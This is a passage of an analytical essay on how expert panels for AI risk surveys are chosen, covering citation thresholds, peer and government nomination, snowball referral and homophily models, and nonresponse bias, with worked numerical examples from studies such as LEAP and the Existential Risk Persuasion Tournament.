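Knowing the specific topic can even bias forecasters. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, researchers gave a probability of 75% or more in 63% of their forecasts about studies in their own area, compared with 51% of their forecasts about other studies. They were no more accurate in their own area, and possibly slightly less. This is a reason to doubt that AI risk specialists' extra knowledge always improves their probabilities.

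In some studies, people with stronger credentials did perform better. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens found that teachers at a technical training institution did significantly better than their students on technical questions. Among the 76 people in natural resource management studied in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, while age, title and employer made no clear difference. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a relevant formal qualification improved health workers' accuracy, but years of work experience did not.

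These findings conflict less than they seem to. The comparisons that favour expertise are mostly between people with some expertise and people with little or none: teachers and students, published and unpublished, academics and the public. Those that find no advantage are mostly among people who are already experts. If that pattern holds generally, a low threshold is useful, but ranking the people above it adds little. The evidence for the threshold is fairly weak, though. For example, the result on publications is one of several comparisons in a small study and could be due to chance.

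Feedback may also explain some of the difference. Burgman and colleagues point out that judgment does improve with experience in work such as weather forecasting, where people find out the next day whether they were right. Someone who has spent twenty years thinking about AI catastrophes has never had that kind of correction, so we should expect seniority to help less with AI risk than with weather forecasting.

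Mauksch, von der Gracht and Gordon (2020) reviewed how foresight studies identify experts in *Who is an expert for foresight?*. They consider experts valuable for exploring plausible futures, but observe that people who work in foresight often leave expertise unquestioned, while decision researchers treat it with suspicion. Steinbeis-SIBE, von der Gracht's business school, introduces the review in *how experts become experts* by noting that the criteria for choosing experts are often unclear. A citation threshold at least makes the criterion clear.

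Thresholds can change a study's results without making them more accurate. Murphy and colleagues note that in an early round of the Expert Survey, published in 2018, researchers with fewer citations and less time in the field were more optimistic about the timing of human-level AI. Sandkühler and colleagues found that senior researchers in the 2023 round were somewhat less worried about extremely bad outcomes. A high citation threshold could therefore shift a panel's answers on both topics.

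LEAP provides a partial test on AI itself because it chose its four groups in very different ways. In its first three waves, the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar forecasts, and the differences between them were rarely statistically significant. This is some evidence that choosing people by citations or by employer makes little difference to forecasts of AI capabilities and adoption. The evidence is weaker for forecasts of catastrophe, where Müller and Bostrom's groups differed much more. LEAP also scores its panelists as their forecasts come due and has citation counts for most of them, so it should eventually be possible to check whether the most cited members were the most accurate.

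## What does it show that peers have named someone an expert?

Peer nomination identifies experts by asking the people who have worked with them. An engineer who stopped publishing when she joined an AI company may have few citations, but her colleagues know how good she is and can name her. The organiser compares the names before inviting anyone and can require several nominations for each person. In snowball referral, each name leads straight to an invitation, so one recommendation is enough.

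### From a blank worksheet to a panel

Okoli and Pawlowski (2004), in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, describe a detailed nomination procedure, using the example of a planned study of what would help e-commerce spread in sub-Saharan Africa. Before thinking of individuals, the researchers fill in a worksheet with the kinds of people who might know something useful (academics, practitioners, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations), along with relevant organisations and publications. This order makes it harder to overlook a whole profession.

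Okoli and Pawlowski then fill in names, starting with their own contacts. They admit that these are limited and biased towards their networks, so they also search journals, national chapters of the Internet Society, a directory of telecommunications ministries and lists of aid organisations.

Next, the team contacts everyone on the worksheet and asks them to name others. The team doesn't invite anyone yet and says that it is gathering biographical information about experts, so it can later leave someone out without withdrawing an offer. It also records who named whom. Okoli and Pawlowski expect this step to produce about 200 names.

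Finally, each researcher separately ranks the people in each of the four groups by their qualifications, such as publications or years in government. The researchers reconcile their rankings and invite people from the top until each group has a panel of 10 to 18. They want at least half of each panel to be people who work in sub-Saharan Africa, so they reserve the first nine places for them and open the other nine to everyone.

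The researchers never count how often a name comes up, so someone named by fifteen people has no advantage over someone named by one. The team uses nominations to find candidates but chooses among them by their records, which brings back some of the problems of publication thresholds.

An organiser who also wants peers to influence the choice has to count their votes. For each kind of knowledge, the organiser chooses nominators from a range of institutions, asks each for the same number of names, and counts how many nominators mention each person. The people with the most mentions get the panel places for that kind of knowledge.

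Both the fixed number of names and the separate counts affect the result. Without a limit, a nominator who lists twenty people has ten times as many votes as one who lists two. The *Expert identification & selection protocol*, for example, limits each of the first experts to naming three more. Counting each specialty's votes separately protects the small specialties. If a study of AI and epidemics asked twenty machine learning researchers and five virologists for names and pooled the votes, the machine learning researchers' favourites could take every place.

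Some methods also give more weight to votes from people who have received many votes, much as Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from web pages that many other pages link to. This makes sense if the best experts are the best at recognising other experts, but it gives extra influence to any group of people who name one another.

Christopoulos's *Peer Esteem Snowballing* (2009) adapts techniques that network researchers developed to study hidden populations, meaning groups with no membership list. Christopoulos argues that a survey can reach a sizable proportion of a small expert population, although the method doesn't provide a robust measure of reliability. The method could suit a narrow specialty, such as testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. It would be much less useful for surveying AI researchers in general, who number in the tens of thousands and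 whose names are already in conference proceedings.

### Three votes from one institute

A vote count is informative only if the nominators formed their opinions reasonably independently of one another.

Suppose an organiser has three places for people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities. Nine nominators, all from different institutions, name three people each. Five candidates get 22 of the 27 votes, and the other five go to five different people. Three more nominators then join, all from the institute where Diaz and Evans work. Each names Diaz, Evans and Adams, who works elsewhere.

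| Candidate | Nine nominators | Twelve nominators | Twelve nominators, with the institute's three counted as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Baker | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Costa | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Diaz | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Evans | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The first nine nominators would have put Adams, Baker and Costa on the panel. With the three extra nominators, Diaz and Evans replace Baker and Costa, even though none of the first nine has changed their mind.

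The newcomers see Diaz's and Evans's work every day, so they may be right about them. But they have all seen the same work and have probably discussed it, so the organiser learns less from their three votes than from three votes by people who don't know each other. If the organiser counts the institute as one nominator, Adams and Baker keep their places, and Costa, Diaz and Evans tie for the third place.

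The organiser could instead forbid people from naming their colleagues. That is simpler, but it discards the votes of the people who know a candidate best. The engineer who stopped publishing might then get no votes, because only her colleagues have seen what she does.

Neither rule deals with nominators from different institutions who trained together or read the same magazine profile. By recording who named whom, as Okoli and Pawlowski recommend, the organiser can at least look for clusters and check how much the result depends on them.

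### Does reputation predict accuracy?

Even a count of independent votes measures reputation, which may not reflect good judgement. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn that reasoning can be perfectly coherent and still have no link to performance, and give the example of an astrologer. A poll of astrologers could well produce a clear list of the leading ones, but that list would be no evidence that their predictions come true.

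In 2010, Burgman and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand that directly tested the link between reputation and accuracy. The participants ranged from relative novices to people with up to 50 years of experience. After briefly describing their backgrounds to one another, they each privately rated everyone in the room, themselves included, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about the workshop's subject. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

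The participants then answered five to ten questions with known answers, giving a best guess and a range for each. In most workshops, they discussed their answers as a group before answering again.

Workshop participants largely agreed about who would do well. People's ratings of themselves correlated with the ratings they got from others at between 0.68 and 0.94. The correlation was high even in workshops where most participants were strangers and had only introductions of about a minute to go on. Nominators who agree may all be responding to the same outward signs, so their agreement is weak evidence that each of them knows something about the candidate's judgement. The most important sign seems to have been length of experience, which was significantly correlated with status in all six workshops, whereas publications and qualifications were each significant in only two.

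Status was a much poorer guide to accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it, with positive values meaning that higher-rated people were more accurate. None was statistically significant, but four of the six were positive before discussion and five of the six were positive afterwards. The average, weighted toward larger workshops, was about 0.18 in both rounds. That also falls just short of statistical significance, and a correlation of that size would account for only about 3% of the variation in accuracy. So reputation may contain a little information about accuracy, but far too little to identify the most accurate people in a group.

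The workshops differ somewhat from peer nomination. Nominators choose a few people from a whole field, often after following their work for years, so they might do better than strangers who have heard a short introduction. However, Burgman and colleagues report that their findings were much the same whether or not participants already knew one another. Including novices should also have helped status predict accuracy, because participants differed more in knowledge.

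Averaging worked well, as it did in DellaVigna and Pope's study. In every workshop but one, the average of the members' best guesses after discussion was about as accurate as the most highly rated member's guesses, or more accurate.

### A hand-picked group in wind energy

In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of recruiting experts. They surveyed wind energy experts around the world in 2015 and again in 2020. They drew up a broad list with help from industry contacts and referrals. Then they and some outside wind specialists picked a smaller group of "leading experts" whom they considered uniquely qualified. This selection was less formal than a vote count, but it also relied on the opinions of people in the field.

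The leading experts were more likely to take part. In 2015, 52% of them responded, compared with 34% of the full list. In 2020, the rates were 30% and 22%. Leading experts made up 22 of the 163 respondents in 2015 and 55 of the 140 in 2020.

The 2015 respondents greatly underestimated how fast costs would fall. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of electricity fell by 28% to 49% for offshore wind, depending on the estimate, and by 28% to 36% for onshore wind. Even in a scenario with only a 10% chance of costs falling further, the median respondent had predicted smaller declines. But the leading experts had predicted bigger reductions than the full sample, and Wiser and colleagues found statistical evidence that the leading experts were more accurate about offshore wind. For onshore wind, respondents were more accurate if they had broad knowledge of the technology or market, or knew about several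 regions. Accuracy had no statistical relationship with the type of organisation a respondent worked for.

This result is more favourable to reputation than the workshops were, and the questions were closer to those in AI risk studies because they asked about the future of a technology. But it rests on one surprise, which is that costs fell faster than nearly everyone expected. Any group that was more optimistic than average would have scored well, whether its optimism came from insight or from enthusiasm for wind power. The same problem would arise with AI if progress turns out to be very fast. Panelists who always expected fast progress would look wise, but that wouldn't tell us whether they are also right about how dangerous AI is.

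In 2020, the leading group expected only slightly larger cost reductions than the full sample, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be because the group had become less select. Judging by the 2015 response rates, the team invited about 42 leading experts that year out of about 480 people, or 9%. In 2020 it invited 184 out of 645, or 29%. If that explains the result, hand-picking may help only when the organisers are very choosy, but two surveys are too few to tell.

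### Experts whom governments nominate

Nominators can also be institutions. They choose the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to a July 2025 membership notice from the UK government, also titled *International AI Safety Report*, the nominators are the 30 countries that Britain invited to its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations. Each picks its own representative, who doesn't need a second nominator's support.

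The nominators interpreted the task very differently. Brazil, China and India chose professors, and Japan chose the chief technology officer of Sony. The American member was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. More than half of the 31 people on the list held posts in governments or international organisations. Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. The 2026 report names both among the nominating countries but does not mention the United States.

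This method gives the report a legitimacy that a panel of highly cited researchers would lack. Kenya and Rwanda each have one representative, the same as China, but would probably have none if members were chosen by citations. A government will also find it harder to dismiss the report as outsiders' work if its own nominee has commented on a draft. Members are expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, which officials are well placed to do.

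A government's nomination, however, is weak evidence of how well someone judges AI risk. A minister may choose an official who understands the country's interests, or one who is available. That official may represent her country very well and have no idea how likely a catastrophic cyberattack is. If someone asked the panel for probabilities, the answers would show what these governments' representatives think, which could be interesting but is a different question from what AI experts think.

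The panel's members give only technical feedback, and the report's organisers don't rely on them for that kind of judgement. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the Chair appoints the writers and a separate group of senior advisers. According to the summary of those procedures in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report can record dissenting views where disagreements persist.

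The United Nations took a different approach to its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* sought people with outstanding expertise for 40 unpaid, three-year places. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and the General Assembly made the appointments. Members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent their countries, but governments had the final say on appointments because they vote in the General Assembly.

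### Few AI risk studies count nominations

Formal peer nomination seems to be rare in recent AI risk elicitations. Saeri and colleagues let participants in the MIT Delphi study suggest colleagues, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also accepted recommendations from people it had invited. Neither team describes counting how many people named each candidate. Formal nomination may be rare partly because it requires an extra round of correspondence before the first invitation goes out. That extra round is hard to justify for a survey of thousands, but it would be manageable for a panel like the one of nine cybersecurity experts, where each place matters much more.

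The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also used referral. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, of whom seven were found through a literature search, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. When the interviewers asked for recommendations, they suggested naming people who had thought deeply about the subject, had a different angle, or might disagree with the person recommending them. This wording would also work well in a request for nominations.

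An organiser collecting nominations could ask for three names and require that one be someone the nominator disagrees with. This would partly offset people's tendency to name those who think as they do. It would also make the number of nominations a person receives more informative, because a nomination from someone who disagrees with them is less likely to be due to friendship or a shared outlook.

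Nominations of this kind would help an organiser find people whom author lists and citation rankings miss, but there is less support for using them to rank those people. Burgman and colleagues conclude that an organiser has to test nominees to find out which ones are accurate. Testing seems to have caused little resentment, since only one of the 124 people who attended the workshops refused to let the researchers use their answers.

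## How do referrals and professional networks shape a panel?

In snowball referral, an organiser writes to everyone who is recommended, without counting recommendations or testing candidates. Like peer nomination, it can find engineers who have stopped publishing, and it is faster, but the people it finds tend to resemble the people it starts from. Direct invitations to contacts and open calls also rely on personal and professional networks, and they have much the same weakness.

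### Three routes and why recruiters use them

In snowball referral, the organiser asks a few people (the seeds) for names. The people they name are the first wave of referrals, who then name the second wave, and so on. A direct invitation goes to someone a team member already knows or knows of, while an open call lets people put themselves forward.

Networks can help with recruitment because people trust the researchers inviting them, as Müller and Bostrom's high response rates among people from their own conferences suggest. Networks are also fast, since a blog post can reach thousands of readers in a day, while building a list from publication databases takes much longer. They can also reach people whose expertise isn't publicly documented, such as those doing unpublished work inside AI companies.

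Organisers who invite only people they chose themselves at least know how many they invited. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) emailed 203 experts for a Delphi study of European AI governance, and 29 (14%) took part in at least one of its two rounds. The team wanted a mix of academics, policymakers, think tank staff and people from industry, but only two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second. Readers can see this shortfall and allow for it.

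When recipients forward an invitation, organisers can no longer count how many people received it. To recruit experts on disinformation, Kruger, Saletta and colleagues (2024) invited 304 people they found through mailing lists, professional networks and publications, and asked them to forward the invitation to other experts (*Sampling and demographics appendix*). The study therefore has no meaningful response rate. Of the 42 panelists who gave a country, 15 were in Australia, where the organisers worked, and only five were in the United States, so the panel probably does not reflect how expertise on disinformation is distributed around the world.

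The MIT Delphi study recruited through four channels. The organisers emailed people from a database they had compiled from conference attendees, authors and professional referrals. They also let participants nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track only the first two channels, through which they invited 826 people and received 163 completed surveys (20%).

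The panel had 272 members, so the other 109 presumably came through the public form and the professional networks. The 20% response rate therefore describes about 60% of the panel, and nobody can calculate a rate for the rest. The 20% figure also combines people from the database with people who were referred, so it doesn't show whether referred people were more likely to respond. The organisers acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about AI than experts in general.

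LEAP used referral much more sparingly. Murphy and colleagues invited 172 people recommended by other invitees, while their extended lists held about 4,000. The panel's eligibility filter for referred people excluded only seven of those who enrolled. The rest had credentials similar to those of the panel as a whole. They averaged 11.6 years of experience and 75% had a postgraduate degree, compared with 12 years and 77% among everyone who answered the first survey. These figures don't measure whether the referred people also shared the outlook of those who recommended them.

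### An open call for people who know about existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, relied more on volunteers. In it, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters. To find the rest, the organisers contacted university departments, research labs and groups that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

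There were few requirements for applying. An early web form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked only for an email address. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 222*, a post on a blog with many readers who follow AI risk, said the organisers wanted people "familiar with x-risk" who could spare about three hours a week for a few months. A longer notice welcomed people who had studied the subject informally and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they qualified.

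Hundreds of people applied, and the organisers offered places to those with the most expertise. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The 80 experts they chose included 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 each on biological and nuclear risks, and nine on climate change.

This screening seems fairly careful, but an organiser can only screen people who apply. Suppose 30% of the qualified people in a field are highly concerned about AI risk. Suppose also that they are three times as likely as the others to see the notice, because they read the blogs that carry it, and twice as likely to apply if they see it. They will then make up 72% of the qualified applicants. If the organiser picks the best qualified of these, and concerned and unconcerned applicants are equally well qualified, the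 panel will still be about 72% concerned. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for the tournament.)

People who think existential risk from AI is a silly idea are less likely to have become "familiar with x-risk". The wording makes sense for a tournament that needed people who could argue about the subject for months. It would have been a poor choice for finding out what AI researchers think, because it selects for an interest that probably goes together with concern.

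### Why people name people like themselves

People have more contact with others who resemble them than with those who don't, a pattern sociologists call homophily. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews decades of studies that found it in marriage, friendship, advice and work, and even in merely knowing about someone, which is all a referral requires.

Some homophily arises without anyone preferring their own kind. If 90% of the people in a building are engineers, most of an engineer's contacts there will be engineers even if she picks them at random. McPherson and colleagues call this baseline homophily, and call anything beyond it inbreeding homophily. Inbreeding homophily can come from personal preference, but also from people meeting through workplaces and associations whose members are already similar. Two researchers who both worry about AI may know each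 other because they work at the same institute.

McPherson and colleagues also distinguish status homophily, which concerns characteristics such as age, education and occupation, from value homophily, which concerns attitudes and beliefs. Value homophily is the bigger danger for an elicitation because attitudes are what the study is meant to measure. But McPherson and colleagues add that attitudes often derive from people's social positions. This helps recruiters, who usually can't find out what people believe before inviting them but can look up where they work.

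A small model can show how much this matters for a panel. Suppose a field has 100 people, 30 of whom are highly concerned about AI risk. Everyone has ten contacts, and all contacts are mutual. When concerned people name someone, they name another concerned person 80% of the time.

These figures also determine how often the other 70 people name a concerned person. The concerned people have 300 contacts in total, 240 with one another and 60 with the others. Because ties are mutual, the others have 60 contacts with concerned people, out of their own total of 700. So they name a concerned person about 8.6% of the time.

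Now suppose the organiser starts with seeds who are 90% concerned, perhaps because the organiser works on AI safety and wrote to friends. The concerned share of the first wave is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 8.6%, or about 73%. The same calculation gives each later wave from the one before. If *p*ₙ is the concerned share of wave *n*, and the seeds are wave 0, then

*p*ₙ₊₁ = 0.8 *p*ₙ + 0.086 (1 − *p*ₙ)

The share of concerned people moves towards its true value of 30%, and with each wave the remaining gap is five sevenths as large as before. The share is 61% in the second wave, 52% in the third, 46% in the fourth and 41% in the fifth, which still overrepresents concerned people by more than a third.

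The result depends heavily on how strongly people prefer their own group, as the following table shows for the same seeds.

| How often concerned people name concerned people | Seeds | First wave | Second wave | Fifth wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no homophily beyond the baseline) | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 56% | 41% | 31% |
| 80% | 90% | 73% | 61% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 58% |

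With no homophily beyond the baseline, the seeds' influence disappears after one wave. At 90% homophily, concerned people are still a majority in the fifth wave.

The effect on a published median can be abrupt. Suppose every concerned person puts the chance of some catastrophe at 20%, and everybody else puts it at 2%. The average for the whole field is 7.4% and the median is 2%. In the first wave, the average is about 15% and the median is 20%. Each wave's own median stays at 20% through the third wave, then drops to 2% in the fourth, when concerned people are no longer a majority. Real opinions vary much more than this, so a real median would move more gradually.

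### What the model assumes

Besides mutual ties and equal numbers of contacts, the model assumes that everyone gives the same number of names, picked at random from their contacts within the stated proportions. It also assumes that people can be referred more than once, so the field never runs out of names, and that everyone invited accepts.

That last assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that concerned people are twice as likely to accept, and that the organiser starts with perfectly representative seeds, 30% of whom are concerned. The first wave will be 46% concerned, the second 59% and the third 67%. The share eventually settles at about 79%, whoever the seeds were. Because the people who accept also supply the next names, a modest difference in willingness compounds with each wave and makes the panel less representative.

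This could realistically happen. LEAP took its referrals from people who had answered its invitation, and people with ties to effective altruism (a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and treats AI catastrophe as a priority) answered more readily than others.

Referrals also favour people with many contacts, because more routes lead to them. If concerned people had twice as many contacts as everyone else, and no other assumption changed, the concerned share would settle at 46% over long chains of referral. An organiser can correct for this if panelists say how many people in the field they know.

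### Can statistics undo the bias?

Public health researchers face the same problem when they study hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs. In 1997, the sociologist Douglas Heckathorn introduced respondent-driven sampling, which makes snowball referral more like statistical sampling.

Participants receive a few numbered coupons to pass on to people they know in the group, which limits how many people each can recruit and lets the researchers trace every chain. The chains run for many waves so the influence of the seeds fades. Participants also report how many members of the group they know, and the researchers give less weight to people with many contacts. Someone with 20 contacts is about twice as likely to enter the sample as someone with 10, so their answers count half as much. In the example where concerned people had twice as many contacts, this weighting would bring 46%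 back down to 30%.

Salganik, in *respondent-driven sampling*, explains that the method's estimates are unbiased if certain conditions hold. This means they would be right on average if the study were repeated many times, but any single estimate can be far off. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated the method on networks and found that even under generous conditions its estimates can vary widely from one sample to the next. They concluded that the method, as researchers then practised it, might be unsuitable for important parts of public health surveillance, even though more than 120 studies had used it.

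The variation comes from bottlenecks, places where few ties connect one part of a network with another. A referral chain that starts on one side may take a long time to cross, so the sample can easily overrepresent that side. Bottlenecks also worsen estimates of other characteristics. In an example from Goel and Salganik (2009), a bottleneck between racial groups worsens estimates of the whole population's gender composition. Similarly, if referrals rarely cross between people who worry about AI catastrophes and people who don't, an organiser may misjudge what share of the field works in industry.

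Suppose each person in the two-group model refers exactly one other, forming a single long chain. Each answer partly repeats the one before it, so the estimate of the concerned share has a larger variance than it would with a simple random sample of the same size. The standard formula for such a chain puts the increase at (1 + 5/7) ÷ (1 − 5/7), or six times. The organiser would therefore need about 600 people to match the precision of a simple random sample of 100. Branching chains need even more people, because one person's referrals tend to resemble one another.

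Researchers using respondent-driven sampling have often planned for twice the sample size. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* used data from nine studies in six countries and concluded that doubling may not be enough.

A panel of AI experts that grows by one or two waves falls far short of the method's conditions. In the model, the share after two waves is 61%, while the true share is 30%. Weighting people by their number of contacts wouldn't help, since everyone in the model has ten. AI experts also don't name contacts at random. Organisers ask them for good people, or for people they disagree with, and the experts may think first of whoever is famous or likely to say yes.

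Some specialties may also be too small for the usual calculations, which assume a population so large that removing the people already in the sample makes no difference. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009) demonstrates that the estimates can be substantially biased when a study samples a large part of its target population, which could easily happen with AI risk. If only 200 people test models for dangerous capabilities and 80 of them join a panel, the last few waves of recruits can come only from whoever is left.

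### Two communities that seldom write together

The 80% in the model is an invented number, and I know of no measurement that could replace it directly.

Co-authorship offers a rough substitute. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into AI safety (keeping AI systems under control and preventing catastrophes) and AI ethics (fairness, accountability and the harm that AI does today). They then labelled the 4,564 people with at least two papers by the papers they had written, and mapped who had written with whom.

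Overall, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. The rates for each community were lower, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, presumably because they also count collaborations with people who work on both. The network included 1,233 authors who wrote only on safety and 1,003 who wrote only on ethics. If these people had picked co-authors at random from this group, about 51% of collaborations would have stayed within one community, which is the baseline homophily. Most of the gap between 51% and 83% would be what McPherson and colleagues call inbreeding homophily.

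Some of the gap, however, comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. Two people who wrote both of their papers together always get the same label, because the label depends on those papers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling breaks this connection, so the comparison can't correct for it. So 83% probably overstates how much authors prefer to work within their own community.

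The safety and ethics communities are connected largely through a few people. The top 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. The figure is still 53% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so this concentration seems to be mainly a feature of the network as a whole and is little evidence about the divide between the two communities.

Their measure of reach is more relevant to recruitment. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher are connected within five steps of co-authorship, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. If a safety researcher named all of her co-authors, they named all of theirs, and so on for five waves, the chain would still miss about 83% of the ethics researchers in the network on average.

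Referral would do better than this because people know many colleagues they have never written a paper with. McPherson and colleagues report that homophily is stronger between people who have several kinds of relationship, and co-authors are often also colleagues or friends. Still, taking all the seeds from one of these communities would be unwise for a study that covers both discrimination and human extinction, as the MIT Delphi study did.

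The tournament provides more direct evidence about a panel's social ties. About 42% of its experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. This doesn't prove that the recruitment methods caused the difference, because many people who work on existential risk have such ties however an organiser finds them. The 42% also covers the experts on climate, nuclear and biological risks, so the share among the 32 AI experts could differ. Going to a meetup once is weak evidence that someone agrees with the people there, but 42% is still a very large share for one movement.

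### Expertise or a shared outlook?

People who work on the same risk are bound to know one another. Volcanologists meet at conferences and recommend each other for panels, and most of them probably think that volcanoes are dangerous, but nobody discounts their warnings for that reason. The tournament experts' ties to effective altruism may likewise simply result from their work. About 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

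This reply is reasonable but incomplete. A panel of specialists will always be full of people who know each other, and excluding everyone with ties to effective altruism would remove a lot of knowledge about AI risk. But volcanologists can check their judgments against eruptions. The evidence on AI catastrophes is so thin that a group of friends can agree for years without finding out that they are wrong.

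An organiser could collect several facts to help separate the two explanations, such as when panelists became concerned. If most were already worried before they studied the subject, their agreement is better evidence of who chooses to enter the field than of what people learn there. If many arrived as sceptics and changed their minds because of their work, that is better evidence that the work itself is persuasive.

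Comparing people who have the same knowledge but different professional ties would also help. A government biosecurity officer and a graduate of an AI safety fellowship might both have spent two years testing whether models can help people make biological weapons. If such people give similar probabilities, their shared knowledge is a plausible explanation, but if the fellowship graduates consistently give much higher ones, something other than knowledge probably explains the difference.

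Accuracy on resolved questions is another clue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. So the tournament's recruiting didn't produce a conspicuously bad group of forecasters. A sharper test would compare the accuracy of experts with and without ties to effective altruism.

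However, the tournament participants who were most convinced that AI is dangerous gave unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future, though not about the next few years. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were. We would expect this error from people whose contacts mostly share their views, but people commonly overestimate how many others agree with them anyway.

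Written reasons can also help show how independent the panelists' estimates are. If forty panelists give the same probability, their agreement is more convincing when they drew on different kinds of evidence than when they all relied on the same two essays.

A majority with one outlook is acceptable in a small panel that meets to develop arguments, provided the panel includes able people on the other side, but it is not acceptable in a survey that reports a percentage as the view of "AI experts".

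### Making referral less dependent on its starting point

Choosing better seeds is the most effective remedy in the two-group model. If half of the seeds are concerned instead of 90%, the first wave is 44% concerned and the second is 40%. Two waves from these seeds get slightly closer to the true 30% than five waves from seeds that are 90% concerned. An organiser can't usually sort seeds by opinion beforehand, but can choose them from different employers, countries and specialties, including both the safety and the ethics communities. Because attitudes often vary with social position, this should also bring in some variety of opinion.

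The organiser's question matters almost as much. Murphy and colleagues asked each person to name two people they expected to largely agree with and two they expected to largely disagree with, and left room for further suggestions. If people in the model followed this instruction exactly and disagreed only about concern, everyone would name two concerned people and two others. The first wave would then be 50% concerned whoever the seeds were, which is still too high but much better than 73%.

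There is some evidence that people can answer such a question. McPherson and colleagues note that when researchers ask people directly whether they have a friend of another race, they search their memories more widely and name ties that a general question about friends would miss. Those extra names are a problem when measuring friendship but useful when recruiting a panel.

The instruction works less well if people ignore invitations that come through someone they disagree with. Suppose 40% of the people named as likely to agree with the referrer accept, but only 20% of those named as likely to disagree. If 90% of the seeds are concerned, about 63% of the first wave would be concerned. The organiser can reduce this problem by leaving the referrer's name out of the invitation, but this loses some of the trust that makes referral attractive.

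Capping the number of people each participant can suggest stops one person from dominating the referrals. Suppose half of 20 seeds are concerned, and 19 seeds suggest two people each while one concerned seed suggests 30. That seed supplies 44% of the names, and the first wave is about 59% concerned. With a limit of three names per person, the same seed supplies 7% of the names and the concerned share falls to 45%. A cap doesn't help if the seeds all think alike, because each can still suggest the maximum number of people.

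Eligibility checks keep out people who know little about the subject, which is especially important for an open call that pays participants. But an expert who shares the referrer's outlook passes a check on publications or experience as easily as one who doesn't. LEAP's filter excluded so few people that it can hardly have changed the mix of opinions.

An organiser can tag each answer with the channel through which the panelist arrived, and compare the channels. Suppose the MIT Delphi study had found an average probability of 15% for some catastrophe. A reader who sees only that average can't tell whether every channel averaged 15%, or whether the 163 people from the tracked channels averaged 12% and the other 109 averaged 19.5%. In the second case, the open form and the professional networks would have raised the result by three percentage points.

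Such comparisons need reasonably large groups. Only 34 panelists rated the least covered risk in the MIT study. If 40% of them came through the untracked channels, that would be about 14 people, enough to detect only a very large difference. Channels can also overlap. The MIT team's database already included people whom professional contacts had recommended, and the same person may receive an email, a colleague's suggestion and a link to the public form. Asking panelists to list every way they heard about the study would account for most of this overlap.

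## How much can refusals change the answers?

Most invitees don't respond, however the organiser found their names. Only 15% responded to the 2023 Expert Survey, for example. The resulting nonresponse bias can be large or small.

### Two formulas for one bias

Suppose an organiser averages the probabilities that come back. The average for everyone invited is a mixture of the respondents' average and the nonrespondents' average, weighted by the size of each group. It follows that the respondents' average is too high by

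share of invitees who don't answer × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average)

A negative result means it is too low.

This formula divides people into two fixed types, but the same researcher might answer in a quiet week and ignore the email before a deadline. Survey statisticians therefore often give each person a response propensity, which is their probability of answering a particular invitation. If *p* is a person's propensity and *y* is the answer they would give, the expected bias is approximately

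covariance of *p* and *y* ÷ average *p*

The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and the average *p* is the expected response rate. The formula works because someone with a propensity of 30% is three times as likely to enter the results as someone with a propensity of 10%, so the respondents' average is an average of *y* weighted by *p*. Subtracting the unweighted average leaves the covariance divided by the average *p*.

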